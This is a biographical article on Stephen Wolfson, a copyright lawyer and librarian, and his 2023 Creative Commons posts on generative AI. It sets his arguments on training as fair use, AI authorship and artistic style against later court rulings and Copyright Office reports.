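# Stephen Wolfson: copyright lawyer, academic librarian and Creative Commons writer on generative AI

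## Legal training, library posts and the connection with Creative Commons

Stephen M. Wolfson is a lawyer and librarian who advises the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) on copyright. He is Assistant General Counsel and Copyright Advisor at the Penn Libraries, according to UCCS's *Stephen Wolfson*, a biography from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, and NISO's *Stephen Wolfson*, from a standards body for libraries and publishers. In the first half of 2023 he wrote six blog posts for Creative Commons (CC), the US non-profit organisation that publishes free standard copyright licences. Five are about generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, music or code in response to instructions. In them Wolfson argued, among other things, that US law should let developers train such models on copyrighted work without permission. He had worked in university libraries for more than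 a decade before he began writing about the subject.

### From Ohio State to Georgia

Wolfson studied political science at Ohio State University and earned a JD, the US professional law degree, from its Moritz College of Law. He also has a Master of Science in Information Studies, a librarian's qualification, from the University of Texas at Austin. Penn Libraries lists all three degrees without dates.

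Wolfson became a reference librarian at the Tarlton Law Library in Austin in 2010 and stayed until 2017. According to the University of Georgia School of Law's *Law school welcomes four* (2019), he headed Tarlton's collection department for two of those years and taught graduate classes there. Two of the classes covered research in copyright and intellectual property. The others covered Texas legal research, basic legal research, citation methods, and how to find law cheaply or for free.

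His next job was copyright librarian at the University of North Texas (UNT) in Denton. Neither Georgia nor Penn gives dates for it. His papers for the UNT library run from December 2017 to May 2018, and Georgia announced his arrival on 16 August 2018, so he can't have spent much more than a year and a half in Denton.

At Georgia he started as Research and Copyright Services Librarian in the Alexander Campbell King Law Library. According to the announcement, *School of Law welcomes two new law librarians* (2018), he helped the law faculty with research, supervised the library's research assistants, and was the library's contact for copyright and scholarly communication (how academics publish and share their work). In 2020 the school promoted him to Librarian II without changing his job title (*Library faculty expands and celebrates promotion*, 2020). He later became Associate Director for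 Research and Copyright Services, but neither university gives the year.

As associate director, Wolfson led a team of research librarians and advised on copyright, open access and open licensing. According to Penn Libraries, he also taught at Georgia, where his courses included Advanced Legal Research and Legal Research and Analysis for law students, and copyright, privacy and First Amendment law for undergraduates. He had moved to Penn by 30 October 2023, the date of the earliest article on his Penn Libraries author page, *Stephen Wolfson*, which already gives his title as Copyright Advisor.

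### What a copyright librarian does

A copyright librarian, who often has a law degree, advises a university's staff and students on what they may do with other people's work. For example, a lecturer may ask whether they can put a book chapter online for a class, or an archivist may ask whether the archive can scan its collection of letters. In *Copyright in the Digital Age*, Courtney lists digital archives, interlibrary loan, electronic reserves and licensing among the sources of such questions, and notes that many librarians have no formal training in answering them.

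UNT had an office for this work, and in 2017 its staff advised on copyright, helped researchers plan how to manage their data, and ran workshops and class visits, according to UNT Libraries' *Scholarly Communication*. Part of the job is making the law usable for busy people. Zerangue did this as UNT's acting copyright services librarian with *Fair Use Checklist*, a form that takes the user through the legal test for fair use step by step.

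Wolfson wrote short explanatory papers. One of them, *Music Copyright: Unraveling the Weirdness* (Wolfson, 2018), is six pages long and covers a subject that confuses even people who know the basics. He first explains that, in general, copyright is a bundle of separate rights, and a licence is a contract that lets somebody use a work in certain limited ways while the owner keeps all other rights. He then explains how music departs from this pattern and introduces four licences common in the field.

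A library would want such a paper to help, for example, a student who wants to use a well-known recording in a short film. A recorded song usually carries two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, often with different owners. Contreras (2022), in a chapter on music licensing, explains that pairing music with video involves both synchronisation rights (for the composition) and master recording rights. Unless an exception applies, the student needs two permissions. If the student's own band plays the song instead, the student needs permission only from the composition's owner.

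If the student gives up on the film and just wants to release the band's version as audio, the owner of the composition can't refuse under US law. Section 115 of the copyright statute provides a compulsory licence that lets anybody record a cover of a song that has already been published. But without the owner's express permission, the band gets no copyright in any new music it composes for the cover. Roberg (2025), in *Dream a Little Dream of Licensing*, thinks this seriously harms jazz. Because the same song can lead to three different answers, a copyright librarian has to find out exactly what the student plans to do before giving one.

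The music paper is one of six in the UNT Digital Library's *Copyright White Papers Collection*, written for the library's staff. Wolfson wrote all six and is their only listed creator. The first, from December 2017, covers section 108(h), a little-used exception that lets libraries and archives copy some published works during the last twenty years of their copyright. A paper from January 2018 covers the first sale doctrine, which lets the owner of a lawful copy lend or resell it. Wolfson argued that the doctrine has no digital counterpart but that libraries can keep lending the physical books they own without worry.

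Another January 2018 paper revisited UNT's policy on electronic course reserves, the readings that lecturers post online for a class, in light of *Cambridge University Press v. Becker*, the publishers' case against Georgia State University. Wolfson discussed the case again in November 2018, soon after moving to Georgia, in a presentation called *eReserves, annotations, and registration*. The other two UNT papers are a comparison of US and European protection for databases (April 2018) and an attempt to make sense of fair use (May 2018).

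None of the six is about AI, but the fair use paper deals with the rule that Wolfson's main argument about AI later depended on.

### Fair use and its four factors

Fair use, set out in 17 U.S.C. § 107, allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Most other exceptions in US copyright law cover a particular activity, such as library copying. Fair use is deliberately open-ended, which makes it powerful but hard to apply. In the UNT paper, Wolfson conceded that lawyers have as much trouble as anyone telling what qualifies.

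He gave a fuller account in February 2023, in Creative Commons' *Fair Use*, the first of his posts on AI. The idea goes back to *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case in which Judge Joseph Story distinguished uses that "supersede the objects" of the original from uses that do not. Modern courts weigh four factors:

1. **Purpose and character of the use.** What is the user doing with the work, and why?
2. **Nature of the original.** Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a work of history, because nobody can own facts or ideas.
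3. **Amount copied.** This covers both how much the user took and how important that part was.
4. **Market harm.** Does the new use damage the market for the original, for instance by serving as a substitute?

A court considers all four factors together, case by case, and a use can be fair even if one factor weighs against it.

Courts have come to put much weight on whether a use is transformative, meaning that it gives the original a new purpose or character. The US Supreme Court made this question part of the first factor in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), and the answer affects the other factors too. Copying a whole work is less likely to seem excessive if the new purpose requires all of it, and a use with a different purpose is less likely to take the original's customers.

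The Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2019) cites a 2011 article by the legal scholar Netanel, who found that courts increasingly treated transformative use as the decisive question in fair use cases. When the use was transformative and the copying was proportionate, the fair use defense almost always succeeded. Research libraries have an interest in a generous reading of fair use, and Netanel's finding predates the Supreme Court's most important recent decision on transformative use.

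That decision was *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, issued on 18 May 2023. Warhol had based *Orange Prince*, a silkscreen portrait, on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, and a magazine later put the portrait on the cover of a tribute issue. The Court held by seven votes to two that this was not fair use (Ochoa, 2023, *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use*).

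Wolfson's sixth CC post, *Everything might be OK! Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), appeared the same day. On his reading, the Court considered only the first fair use factor and one specific use. Both pictures had the same purpose, however different they looked, because both were used as magazine portraits of the same man. By the same logic, Warhol's paintings of soup cans were safe because people don't buy them as a substitute for soup.

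In the post, Wolfson also complained that the Court gave no clear guidance on how much further than an adaptation a transformative fair use must go. Copyright owners control "derivative works", which the statute defines as works that somebody has "recast, transformed or adapted". A film version of a novel transforms the novel in the everyday sense, but the studio still has to pay for the rights. Wolfson therefore agreed with the Court that a transformative fair use must do more than adapt the original. Despite the lack of guidance, he thought the ruling was narrow enough to change little. Ochoa was more concerned, as the word "destabilizes" in the title suggests. On either view, a fair use argument after *Warhol* is much safer if it relies on a different purpose rather than a different look.

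### Wolfson's status at Creative Commons

CC is best known for its licences. An author attaches one to a photograph or textbook, for example, and anyone may then reuse the work on the stated conditions, such as giving credit. In *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (2023), CC explained that the licences apply only where copyright law requires permission. An author can't use one to forbid something that fair use already allows.

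CC also campaigns on policy. In *Better Sharing for Generative AI* (2023), the first post in its AI series, it supported policies that let new creators build on shared culture while respecting the legitimate interests of existing creators. By 2026 it was publishing policy briefs on topics such as charging AI companies to crawl websites. Because CC takes positions in the debate over AI and copyright, it matters whether Wolfson wrote as its lawyer or as an outsider who agreed with it.

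Wolfson's posts read in some places as the work of a CC team member and in others as that of a guest. CC described the series as the work of "the CC team and invited guests" without saying which authors were which. In his first contribution, on 17 February 2023, Wolfson kept some distance from CC, noting what it had argued elsewhere and then giving his own view as "I". Four days later, in *This Is Not a Bicycle*, he wrote "At Creative Commons, we have been paying attention to generative AI for several years" and mentioned panel discussions that "we" had recently hosted. A few paragraphs later he used "I" again, to say that he can't draw. *Zarya of the Dawn*, from 27 February, uses "we". On 23 March, in *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* (2023), he called all of these "my previous posts". The *Warhol* post gives "our initial opinion" and states what CC "continues to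 believe".

The picture credits also hint at Wolfson's connection with Creative Commons. The images in the first post are credited "by Creative Commons". From the second post on, Wolfson made some of the illustrations with AI tools, and these are credited to "Stephen Wolfson for Creative Commons". They include a bicycle, a grunge band of superheroes and, in *Style, Copyright, and Generative AI Part 2* (2023), an artist painting with a machine. Each time, CC gives up "any rights it holds" in the image. That wording would suit an employee, a contractor or a volunteer equally well.

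Readers at the time could easily have been unsure which he was. In *Training AI for Generative*, a thread on an open education forum, Levine (2023) recommended the fair use post, crediting it to Wolfson, and later congratulated "the CC team" on the series.

CC's own biography of him, *Stephen Wolfson*, on the CC website, is better evidence. It gives his job as associate director at Georgia, lists earlier jobs at UNT and Austin, and includes no position at CC. The page is badly out of date, since it still listed him at Georgia in July 2026, almost three years after his first article for Penn. But it describes the job he held around the time of the posts, and it would have been odd for CC to leave out a staff role there. Penn's biography also lists no job between Georgia and Penn.

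Wolfson is not listed on the team page that Creative Commons had online in July 2026 or on the October version, *Our Team*, though a 2026 staff list doesn't show who worked there in 2023. According to CC's *Congratulations and Farewell*, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson was senior counsel there before becoming general counsel. Neither the biography nor the posts give Wolfson that title or any other staff post at CC. CC credits him only by name on its *copyright law* page.

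The terms of the arrangement, including whether CC paid him, are not public. Most likely he was an outside contributor with a job at Georgia, and CC let him write some of the posts on its behalf.

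## The 2023 case that training AI on copyrighted work is fair use

In January 2023 a group of visual artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney, whose software turns written descriptions into pictures. The artists said both companies had infringed copyright by training models on their work and as many as 5 billion other works. On 17 February Creative Commons published Wolfson's answer to this claim, in which he argued that fair use should cover training, even on billions of images. He left the suit's other claims for later posts.

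### How an image model is trained

Wolfson began with the technology, because his legal argument depends on what happens to an image during training. Stability AI used a dataset called LAION, which has more than 5 billion entries. Each entry is a web link to an image and its accompanying text. The dataset doesn't contain the images, so the developer has to download them for training.

Software then adds random noise to each picture, and a neural network learns to remove it. After enough training, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture remains. A tool called CLIP captures how text and images relate, so a prompt such as "a lighthouse in a storm" can steer the result. The model works in a latent space, a compressed numerical description in which similar things lie close together. According to Wolfson, the finished model contains representations of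 what things are supposed to look like and no copies of the training images.

### The argument, factor by factor

On the first factor, the purpose of the use, Wolfson argued that artists make pictures for people to look at, while developers use them only as data. A painting of a horse helps the model relate the word "horse" to certain shapes, whether or not it is a good painting.

He relied on two earlier cases about search tools. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Google Books case, a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books and keep the scans for a searchable database. Google needed the books to build the search tool and wasn't offering them as reading. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, a photographer sued a search engine for showing thumbnails of his pictures, and the court found fair use for much the same reason. The comparison works well for the copying but less well for the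 product, because a search engine helps people find a photograph, while an image generator makes pictures that a client might use instead of hiring the artist.

The second factor, the nature of the originals, leans towards the artists because their pictures are creative. Wolfson argued that this factor rarely decides a case. He also thought a model might extract only unprotected facts and ideas about how a concept looks.

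The third factor is the amount copied, and the developers copied entire images. Wolfson argued that the training wouldn't work with anything less. In Google Books, the court cared less about how much Google had scanned than about how much the public could see, which was only "snippets". Wolfson said that image models show users even less of the originals, because they don't store the training images or paste pieces of them together.

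Wolfson found the fourth factor, market harm, the hardest. He conceded that AI pictures could compete with the artists' work and that software makes them quickly, but he thought this might be the wrong comparison. Under *Campbell*, a transformative use is less likely to replace the original, so he asked only whether using pictures *as training data* harmed their market. He concluded that it didn't, because the originals "were not in the data market". The answer could be different if a court also counts the pictures that the trained model produces.

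Wolfson's view of copyright's purpose informed his analysis of all four factors. The US Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights to promote progress, and Wolfson thought that blocking a useful technology would defeat that purpose. He cited *Universal City Studios v. Sony* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that the maker of the Betamax video recorder was not liable because the machine had substantial lawful uses. He also cited *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Court held that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java code was fair. Both rulings accommodated new technology, but *Sony* helps AI developers less than it seems to, because they do the copying themselves, whereas Sony's customers did the recording.

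Wolfson preferred to deal with artists' objections outside court. When Stability AI announced that artists could opt their work out of training for Stable Diffusion, he called this imperfect but "at least a start". He hoped that norms, best practices and dialogue would do more good than lawsuits, which might set bad precedents for future technology. An opt-out still requires artists to find out about the training and object in time. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) explains that European Union law lets developers mine lawfully accessed works for commercial AI training unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form.

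### Warhol v. Goldsmith

When Wolfson wrote the February post, the Supreme Court had heard *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* but not decided it. He warned that the ruling might change the law on transformative use, though he expected highly transformative uses to remain fair use. The post Creative Commons published on 18 May had a relieved tone and made three points.

The first was that the ruling covered only the magazine portrait. Creative Commons named two other uses of the photograph that the Court had not ruled on: making the whole series of Prince portraits, and making *Orange Prince* without putting it on a magazine cover.

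The second was the complaint about the unclear line between fair uses and derivative works. The third was that the majority undervalued transformation. The post agreed with Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, that fair use itself advances creativity. It also criticized the Court's emphasis on the commercial nature of the use, since *Campbell* had found a plainly commercial use to be fair. Still, it concluded that the decision left plenty of room for remixes and other art built on existing work. Menell and Mtima (2024), in *Exploring the Economic, Social, and Moral Justice Ramifications of the Warhol Decision*, saw the majority opinion as much more damaging to the free culture movement, to which CC belongs, than the post did.

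It isn't clear whether Wolfson wrote the May post alone. It lists no co-author, but it is written on CC's behalf, so its views are best treated as CC's as well as his.

The post doesn't discuss AI, but its first point matters for training. If courts judge each use separately, a developer can defend the training even if some of the model's pictures infringe. Under the same approach, a court may also ask what the training is for, and making more pictures is closer to an artist's purpose than building a search index.

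### Memorised training data

Wolfson stated as fact that models don't store their training images, but later evidence shows that this is too simple. In its 2026 brief, Creative Commons acknowledged that models sometimes memorise parts of copyrighted works and reproduce them. It called this "generally uncommon" and unintended, and cited several studies of language models. It also said developers can reduce the risk, for example by blocking outputs that look like famous *Star Wars* characters.

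The point has been in dispute in the artists' own case since 2023. In October of that year Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims against Stability AI but let the artists try again, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. He told them to give plausible facts about how Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of the training images. After they refiled, Orrick allowed part of the new complaint to proceed in August 2024. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) quotes him as saying that the type of infringement claim would depend on how Stable Diffusion works. Orrick therefore treated Wolfson's premise as an open question.

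Memorisation doesn't defeat the fair use argument by itself. A court could still find the training fair and hold the developer responsible for the occasional copy the model produces. But memorisation does weaken the comparison with Google Books, where it mattered that readers couldn't get the full text.

Song lyrics are a harder test of the fair use argument, because they are short and a model can easily reproduce a recognisable part. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over lyrics. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output involved (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

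### Bartz and Kadrey

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled, two days apart, that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use in the cases before them. Both thought the training was highly transformative. The rulings are good evidence for Wolfson's first step and for his prediction that transformative use would survive *Warhol*.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training of Claude "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them, according to his summary in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025). But Alsup wrote in the *Order on Fair Use* that Anthropic had also downloaded at least 5 million books from Library Genesis and at least 2 million from the Pirate Library Mirror, knowing they were pirated. It kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again. Alsup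 held that fair use didn't cover this permanent library of pirated books.

Judge Alsup went further in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). He suggested that pirating a book that is otherwise available is infringement even if the developer trains on the copy and immediately deletes it, but said he didn't need to decide the case on that basis. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

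Wolfson's February post doesn't consider where a developer gets its copies. He was writing about links to images on the web, and he described the training copies as "transitory". *Bartz* shows that a developer can win on the training question and still owe a large sum for how it collected and kept the data. Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, gave piracy less weight. Bruni explains in *Training on Trial* that, for Chhabria, piracy didn't settle the fair use question.

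In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Chhabria held that because Meta's use was highly transformative, the plaintiffs "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor", market harm (Sookman (2025), in *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*). To show market harm, they argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but it couldn't produce long excerpts even when testers tried to force it to. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria answered that authors aren't entitled to control that market, according to *Book authors made the wrong arguments in Meta AI training case*.

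### Market harm since 2023

The licensing argument bears on Wolfson's claim that the originals weren't in a data market. That claim is much less accurate now, because developers license works for training. Creative Commons noted that they pay with money or with benefits such as custom tools. These licenses may not matter legally, because the argument risks being circular. A lost fee counts as harm only if the owner had a right to charge it, and the owner has no such right if the training is fair use. Bruni warns courts against inventing speculative markets in this way, but also against dismissing real ones too quickly. *Kadrey* supports Wolfson's conclusion but not his reasoning.

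Chhabria was much more interested in the theory of market dilution, which the authors had barely argued. Under this theory, AI harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copies a particular book. He doubted this would hurt famous writers much, but thought it could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". In future cases with better evidence, he wrote, "it seems like the plaintiffs will often win" (Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case*). These remarks weren't necessary to the decision, so they don't bind other courts (Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models*, 2025). Alsup had rejected the same theory in *Bartz* as too speculative.

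The US Copyright Office had endorsed the theory of market dilution the month before, in a draft report on AI training. The Office concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized the draft in a piece Techdirt republished as *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs*. It mainly objected that the Office had confused training a model with using it to produce similar works.

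The EFF also thought the dilution theory had no precedent and rested on guesswork. Suppose a developer trains a model on one of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels, along with millions of other works, and somebody later uses the model to write romances. The EFF doubted that Quinn's readers would buy those instead. Even if they did, it argued, copyright doesn't protect authors from competition by books that copy nothing.

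Sales figures could overcome the doubt about Quinn's readers, but the argument about competition raises a legal question on which Alsup and Chhabria disagree. Wolfson's case is also most vulnerable to this argument. He used *Campbell* to argue that a transformative use is unlikely to replace the original. Bruni thinks this reasoning fails for AI training, because a developer can use a book for a completely new purpose and still produce a machine that writes competing books. If higher courts accept market dilution, Wolfson can no longer set the competition aside by looking only at the training.

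### The first appeal and the cases still open

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross's contractors used thousands of these headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with good and bad answers from court opinions.

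The court ruled against Ross in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, and the opinion, by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), describes the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". Its system wasn't generative and could only return passages from existing judgments, so the ruling doesn't decide the artists' case. But it weakens the simplest version of Wolfson's argument, because Ross's software also used the headnotes as data and Ross still lost. Developers will probably also have to show that the finished product serves a different purpose from the works it was trained on.

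Mills takes the ruling much more broadly, to mean that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. This reading needs caution because the court's own summary gives competition and similar purpose as its reasons. Campaigners are predictably divided over the ruling. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision "a Disservice to Fair Use" in its full title.

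In February 2026 Orrick postponed the hearing on whether to decide the artists' case without a trial from November 2026 to 17 February 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies*, 2026), exactly four years after Wolfson's post. Stability AI also faces a suit from the picture agency Getty Images, most of which survived a motion to dismiss in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026*, 2026).

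A ruling on OpenAI may come sooner. Newspapers and authors are suing it in combined cases that were awaiting a fair use decision in early November. The technology industry's brief, described in CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), makes nearly the same argument as Wolfson did, that developers copy works to extract statistical patterns, not to offer them to readers. US courts had not settled the question as of 5 November 2026 (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026).

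### Creative Commons in 2026

Creative Commons is now more guarded than Wolfson was in 2023. In its January 2026 brief, CC said that US courts decide case by case whether training is fair use, but didn't argue that it is. It listed questions that may affect the answer, including how the developer got the data and whether it guards against memorisation. CC still opposes expanding copyright and holds that facts and ideas should be free for everyone. But it also wants AI developers to give something back, and is developing CC Signals, a framework meant to give creators and the owners of collections a say in how AI uses what they share. Wolfson had also looked for answers outside copyright law, though he asked less of developers.

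## The 2023 posts on AI authorship, artistic style and liability for users

After the post on training, Wolfson wrote four posts between 21 February and 24 March 2023 about the pictures that image models produce. Two are about who, if anyone, owns an AI picture. The other two are about artists whose style a model can imitate, and whether the model's developer is responsible when a user infringes those artists' copyright.

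### The bicycle and the prizewinner

For the post that Creative Commons published on 21 February, Wolfson typed the single word "bicycle" into DALL-E 2, an image generator. It produced a slightly distorted yellowish-white bicycle with a basket, leaning against a brick building. He hadn't asked for the colour, the basket or the building, and described himself as "mostly a spectator".

Since no person had made those choices, Wolfson thought that no person should own the picture. CC had argued for years that AI output shouldn't have copyright without "significant and direct human creative input". This fits the US human authorship requirement, under which copyright protects only what a human being has created. Leaving the picture unowned also lets anyone reuse it without worrying about a copyright claim.

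Wolfson contrasted the bicycle with the work of Jason Allen, who won the Colorado State Fair's digital arts competition in 2022 with an image made in Midjourney. Allen spent nearly 80 hours on it. He adjusted his prompts to produce hundreds of images, chose three, reworked them with other digital tools and printed them on canvas. Wolfson argued that as a user's prompts become more creative, DALL-E looks less like an independent generator and more like an artist's tool.

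To decide the cases in between, he borrowed a scheme from a 2020 blog post by three legal scholars, Hugenholtz, Quintais and Gervais. They divided the making of an AI work into three stages:

- **Conception:** a person plans and specifies the work.
- **Execution:** the model produces drafts.
- **Redaction:** the person refines the drafts.

On this view, copyright should protect the result only if it shows a person's creative choices. Wolfson's bicycle involved almost no conception or redaction, while Allen did a lot of both. The scheme helps a court find the human choices but not decide how many are enough. The 80 hours don't help with that either, because copyright rewards creative choices rather than effort.

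### Zarya of the Dawn

The US Copyright Office gave its own answer the same month, in a decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel by Kristina Kashtanova with pictures from Midjourney. The Office cancelled the book's original registration because the application hadn't excluded the material that no human had created, according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*. The new registration covers Kashtanova's text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and pictures. Kashtanova can therefore object if somebody reprints the comic, but probably not if somebody takes a single unedited picture from it.

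Wolfson reported in the Creative Commons post of 27 February that Kashtanova had used "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. This didn't persuade the Office, which was concerned with control, because a prompt can "influence" the picture but can't dictate it. The first prompt produces four images, and the user can't predict any of them. A photographer chooses the framing, the lighting and the exposure. The difference is one of degree, though, since a street photographer doesn't choose who walks into the frame.

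Wolfson thought it too simple to call the decision a loss for the artist. Kashtanova kept rights in the text and layout, and the Office said it would register AI material that a human had sufficiently edited. Kashtanova criticized the decision but also called it a "great day" for people who create with Midjourney, and Midjourney's general counsel was pleased too. Wolfson added that limits on copyright leave more material for other artists to build on.

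He also cautioned that the decision's reach was limited, since it concerned one tool, other tools give their users more control, and the Office's registration decisions do not bind federal courts.

### The Copyright Office's 2025 report and Thaler v. Perlmutter

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its general position in January 2025, after reviewing more than 10,000 comments. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the Office said that copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. Artists can use AI as an aid without losing protection. The Office saw no need for new legislation.

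This matches what Wolfson said about the bicycle, but the Office gave prompting much less weight than he had. It concluded that with current technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). To show why, it used an AI tool to make a picture of a cat in a robe. The picture followed the prompt, but the prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, or the human hand that also appeared (Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*). The Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting changes this conclusion.

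The report also complicates the idea of redaction. According to Mondaq's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs*, the Office doesn't consider choosing one output from several a creative act. It does protect a person's own drawing after AI has enhanced it, to the extent that the person's expression remains perceptible. By this standard, Allen's best claim would rest on what he did to the three images with other tools, and most of the 80 hours might not count toward authorship. Wolfson's general point still holds, but his suggestion that better prompts gradually turn a user into an author does not fit the Office's current view. The words "current technology" allow for a different answer if models come to follow instructions more exactly.

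In the *Zarya* post, Wolfson hoped that *Thaler v. Perlmutter* would bring more guidance. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine and tried to register a picture it made, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in 2025, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear the case (Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

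The appeals court held that the statute requires a human to have authored the work "in the first instance". Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case leaves this ruling in place but doesn't prevent the justices from taking up human authorship in another case. *Thaler* therefore supports CC's position on pictures made without human creative input. It gives little help with a case like Allen's, because Thaler sought protection for a picture that the machine had made on its own.

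### Grunge, comic books and Greg Rutkowski

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish artist known for epic fantasy scenes, including illustrations for Dungeons & Dragons. In his Creative Commons post of 23 March, Wolfson cited a magazine report that people had used Rutkowski's name at least 93,000 times to make pictures with Stable Diffusion. If software could imitate Rutkowski faster and for less money, people might have little reason to hire him. Wolfson also recognised that artists may feel cheated even if they lose no income, because they have spent years developing a style that anybody can now request by name.

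He doubted that copyright should solve this problem. Copyright protects an artist's expression of an idea but leaves the idea itself free for others. For example, nobody owns grunge's sludgy guitars and intense vocals, but copyright protects Nirvana's "Smells Like Teen Spirit". If Nirvana and Pearl Jam had owned the grunge sound, the later band Silverchair might have been in legal trouble. *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, an American series that people often take for Japanese anime, might not exist if somebody owned the anime style.

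Comic books are a harder case because copyright may protect a character, and Wolfson found it unclear how far this protection covers the way an artist draws that character. Jack Kirby and Todd McFarlane, for example, both drew Spider-Man, in styles so distinctive that readers can recognise their other work without seeing a name.

Wolfson also described three cases that don't fit the usual rule:

- In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures*, the court called style "one ingredient of 'expression'".
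- In *Malden Mills v. Regency Mills*, a shared "style of representation" was among the reasons for finding two works too similar.
- In *Williams v. Gaye*, an appeals court upheld a verdict that the song "Blurred Lines" had copied Marvin Gaye. The dissenting judge objected that the majority had let Gaye's family copyright a musical style, and the majority called this "hyperbole".

Wolfson's conclusion depends on substantial similarity, the test of whether a later work is close enough to an earlier one's protected expression to infringe. In the version he described, a court compares the works' objective features and also asks how similar an ordinary person would find them. He concluded that style can count towards substantial similarity in both parts of the test but does not determine it alone. Imitating an artist may therefore infringe copyright in some cases, but working in a similar style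 isn't automatically copying.

### Sobel's case for protecting some styles

Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, called the slogan "You can't copyright style" meaningless at best and probably wrong. In his footnotes, he cites Wolfson's post as an example of playing down the risk of infringement by saying that models copy only style. This is a little unfair to Wolfson, who acknowledged that copying a style can sometimes infringe. But Wolfson's opening summary says that copyright generally doesn't protect style, and a hurried reader could easily take that to mean the same as the slogan.

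Sobel defines style as the combined effect of many expressive choices. Copyright can protect an original combination of elements, such as watercolour and a high viewpoint, that nobody can own individually. The artist in *Steinberg* had drawn a *New Yorker* cover in which Manhattan is large and the rest of the world shrinks towards the horizon. A film company's poster used different landmarks but a similar viewpoint, similar lettering and the same "sketchy, whimsical style". The court ruled for the artist without a trial.

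Sobel and Wolfson disagree less here than Sobel's rhetoric suggests. Both want courts to decide case by case, and both accept that style can be part of protected expression. Sobel also says that he is describing the law, not defending it, and that there are powerful arguments for narrower protection. He could therefore share Wolfson's worry that ownership of styles would discourage new work.

Wolfson and Sobel differ over a picture that shares only its style with an artist's work. In 2022 a Reddit user adapted Stable Diffusion using 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert, who works in animation, and released the result. If someone asks this model for a princess in an airport, a scene Mengert has never drawn, Wolfson thinks the style alone can't make the picture an infringement. Sobel argues that the countless small choices that make the picture look like Mengert's work may together be protected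 expression, even though the scene is new.

Sobel also questions whether a court must compare the new picture with a single earlier work, as Wolfson's account assumes. He imagines a painter who has made 500 portraits. An AI portrait in her style might not be close enough to any one of them to infringe. But if she has published all 500 in a book, and a user asks the AI for page 501, a jury could find the result too similar to the book as a whole. Sobel concludes that a strict rule that courts compare single works would just encourage artists to package their work differently.

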